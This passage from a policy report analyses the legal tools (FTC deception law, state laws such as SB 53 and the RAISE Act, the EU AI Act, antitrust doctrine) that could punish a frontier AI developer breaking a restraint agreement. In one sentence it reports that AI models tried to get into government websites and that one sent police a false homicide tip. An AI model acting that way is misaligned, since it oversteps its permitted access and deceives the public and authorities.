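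States can act faster, but the administration has opposed them too. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable" in a letter to the state's Senate majority leader, a fellow Republican. The bill had passed a House committee without opposition and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

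A developer considering defection in December 2026 could therefore expect a new federal law to take at least many months, longer than the usual gap between leading US developers. A public scandal might speed up legislation, but a training run that started too early would probably not cause one unless something went wrong.

The administration can act much faster by blocking model releases. ARI wrote in August that it was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on the basis of "unspecified criteria". Blocking a release would hurt a defector far more than most fines. But a company that doesn't know why the government blocks a model can't avoid the penalty by keeping an agreement, so the power does little to deter defection. If the government published its criteria and they included verified breaches of restraint agreements, blocking releases would be one of the strongest punishments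 available.

### Reporting a broken promise to the FTC

Under existing law, competitors only have to give an authority evidence that the defector did something illegal, without persuading a legislature to act. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so the FTC can pursue a company that misleads its customers about safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the public commitments in the White House Accord could allow the FTC to punish developers that break them. It also asks what would happen to a new developer that had never signed.

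The law punishes deception rather than racing, so a company that secretly broke a published promise would be vulnerable to legal action. If it announced its withdrawal before racing, it would not have deceived anyone. The FTC would also find it easier to build a case around hidden security flaws than around a model released too early, since customers may have welcomed the early release.

The FTC's first penalty is usually weak. It cannot fine a company for a first offense for most deceptive promises, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that it could not use its quickest route to court to recover money for consumers. A first case typically ends in an order, often lasting 20 years, to stop the deception. Breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

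The second penalty can be severe but slow. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order over deceptive privacy promises and paid no fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. In the two-developer example, a penalty seven years after the breach is worth only about a fifth of its face value, so a defector that gained 2 would have to lose about 9.5 to be deterred.

A first order can still penalize a company if it takes away what the company gained. In 2021, the FTC required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. A similar order to delete a forbidden frontier model would remove much of a defector's lead. Such an order would be much harder to justify legally, however, because Everalbum had misused its customers' data, while a developer that trained a model too soon might have obtained all its data lawfully.

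### The FTC's investigation

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. News of the investigation came on 30 September, one day after the White House Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In mid-October the agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

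Each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. In September, FTC chairman Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that ends in a real attack. By early December, the FTC did not seem to have brought a case or reached a settlement.

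The FTC subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a warning to any developer that wants to report another, because investigators may ask the accuser the same questions. In October alone, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

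Ferguson also belongs to the White House's new AI task force, which Engadget thought was aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation. An FTC that shares the president's priorities might punish a developer for hiding a dangerous flaw, but it would have little reason to punish one for developing AI too fast.

### State and European penalties

ARI counted three US states with laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks by August 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has SB 315. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, including the models behind all the leading chatbots, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since August 2026.

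| Law | Who enforces it | What a defector might be punished for | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The FTC | Deceiving consumers | Usually none at first, then more than $50,000 for each violation of an order |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Not following its own safety framework, making false statements about it, or not reporting a serious incident | $1 million per violation |
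| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general | Making false statements or not filing required reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Not assessing and reducing the severe risks of a general-purpose model | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 could help a restraint agreement because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and makes it illegal not to follow it. If each member of an agreement wrote the agreed limits into its own framework, the state could punish a member that secretly ignored them. The companies would still need to avoid breaking antitrust law when they agreed on the wording. A member could also leave by publishing a revised framework with its reasons, so the law would deter secret cheating more than open withdrawal.

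The $1 million fine is far too small, though. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's annualized revenue in September, it is about ten minutes of sales. Even repeated violations would be cheap if the forbidden model gave the company a lead. An attorney general can seek larger penalties by combining SB 53 with general consumer law. California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of its consumer laws, and courts can consider how many people were misled when they count violations.

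The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, a large fine but possibly still less than the gain from breaking the agreement. If racing raised the company's sales by a tenth for one year, it would take in an extra $5 billion. Even if only a third of that were profit, that alone would exceed the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which would hurt the company more. But the AI Act does not require anyone to slow down, so a developer that broke a pacing agreement would face no EU penalty if it properly assessed and reduced its model's risks.

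No authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under these AI laws by early December 2026. States had taken more action under their ordinary consumer laws. Besides California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, eight states sued OpenAI in October over young users' safety and mental health, according to The News International. None of these cases had yet led to a penalty, so developers still had to guess how severely courts would treat a broken safety promise.

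### Why developers may lobby together

Competitors that jointly boycott a defector risk an antitrust suit, but they can usually join in asking the government to act against the defector. *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) concerned railway companies that had campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to seek legislation together, even if they want to damage a rival. It reasoned that a representative government depends on people being able to tell it what they want. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that this protection, now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, covers appeals to executive officials, and a later case extended it to agencies and courts.

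Five developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to ban a sixth from training larger models, or send the FTC a joint complaint. The protection does not cover a sham, where companies use the procedure itself to harm a competitor and don't care about the result. A lawsuit is a sham if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it and the real aim is to burden a competitor. Deliberate lies are also riskier in a complaint to an agency than in a political campaign.

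In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C. had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court condemned the boycott even though the lawyers wanted a change in the law, because they were using the boycott to force the government to act. Developers that jointly stopped training until Congress passed a law might face the same objection.

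In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers packed a private association's meeting to keep a competing plastic product out of the association's model electrical code. The Court refused to protect them, even though many governments routinely copied that code into law. Lobbying inside the Frontier Model Forum would probably be unprotected too, even if regulators later adopted its standards. The doctrine thus lets developers jointly ask for a punishment but does not let them jointly carry it out.

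### When the parties can no longer forgive

A statute remains in force and a prosecution can continue even if competitors settle their dispute. If the injured company accepts the defector's apology, California's attorney general can still pursue the case and compel both companies to hand over evidence. A private lawsuit would be weaker in this respect because the company that brought it could drop it as part of a deal.

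Like automatic triggers, this firmness makes it harder to correct mistakes, such as a statutory limit that has become useless. Anthropic's framework suggests letting developers challenge penalties through fast-track court review.

Companies can still soften a penalty through politics. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of $10 million, and $30 million for repeated violations. The industry lobbied against the bill, and the governor negotiated amendments that cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Prosecutors can also settle, and a new administration can change an agency's priorities. But this leniency depends on officials and voters, so a defector can't count on it as much as it could count on leniency from a competitor that loses money every day the punishment lasts.

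Competitors can still agree to keep quiet about a breach before anyone has complained. Anthropic's June framework would make this harder by allowing independent evaluators to publish their concerns and protecting employees who report violations to the authorities. A stronger rule would require evaluators to report a breach directly to the attorney general, so that the case would begin before the companies could settle it between themselves.
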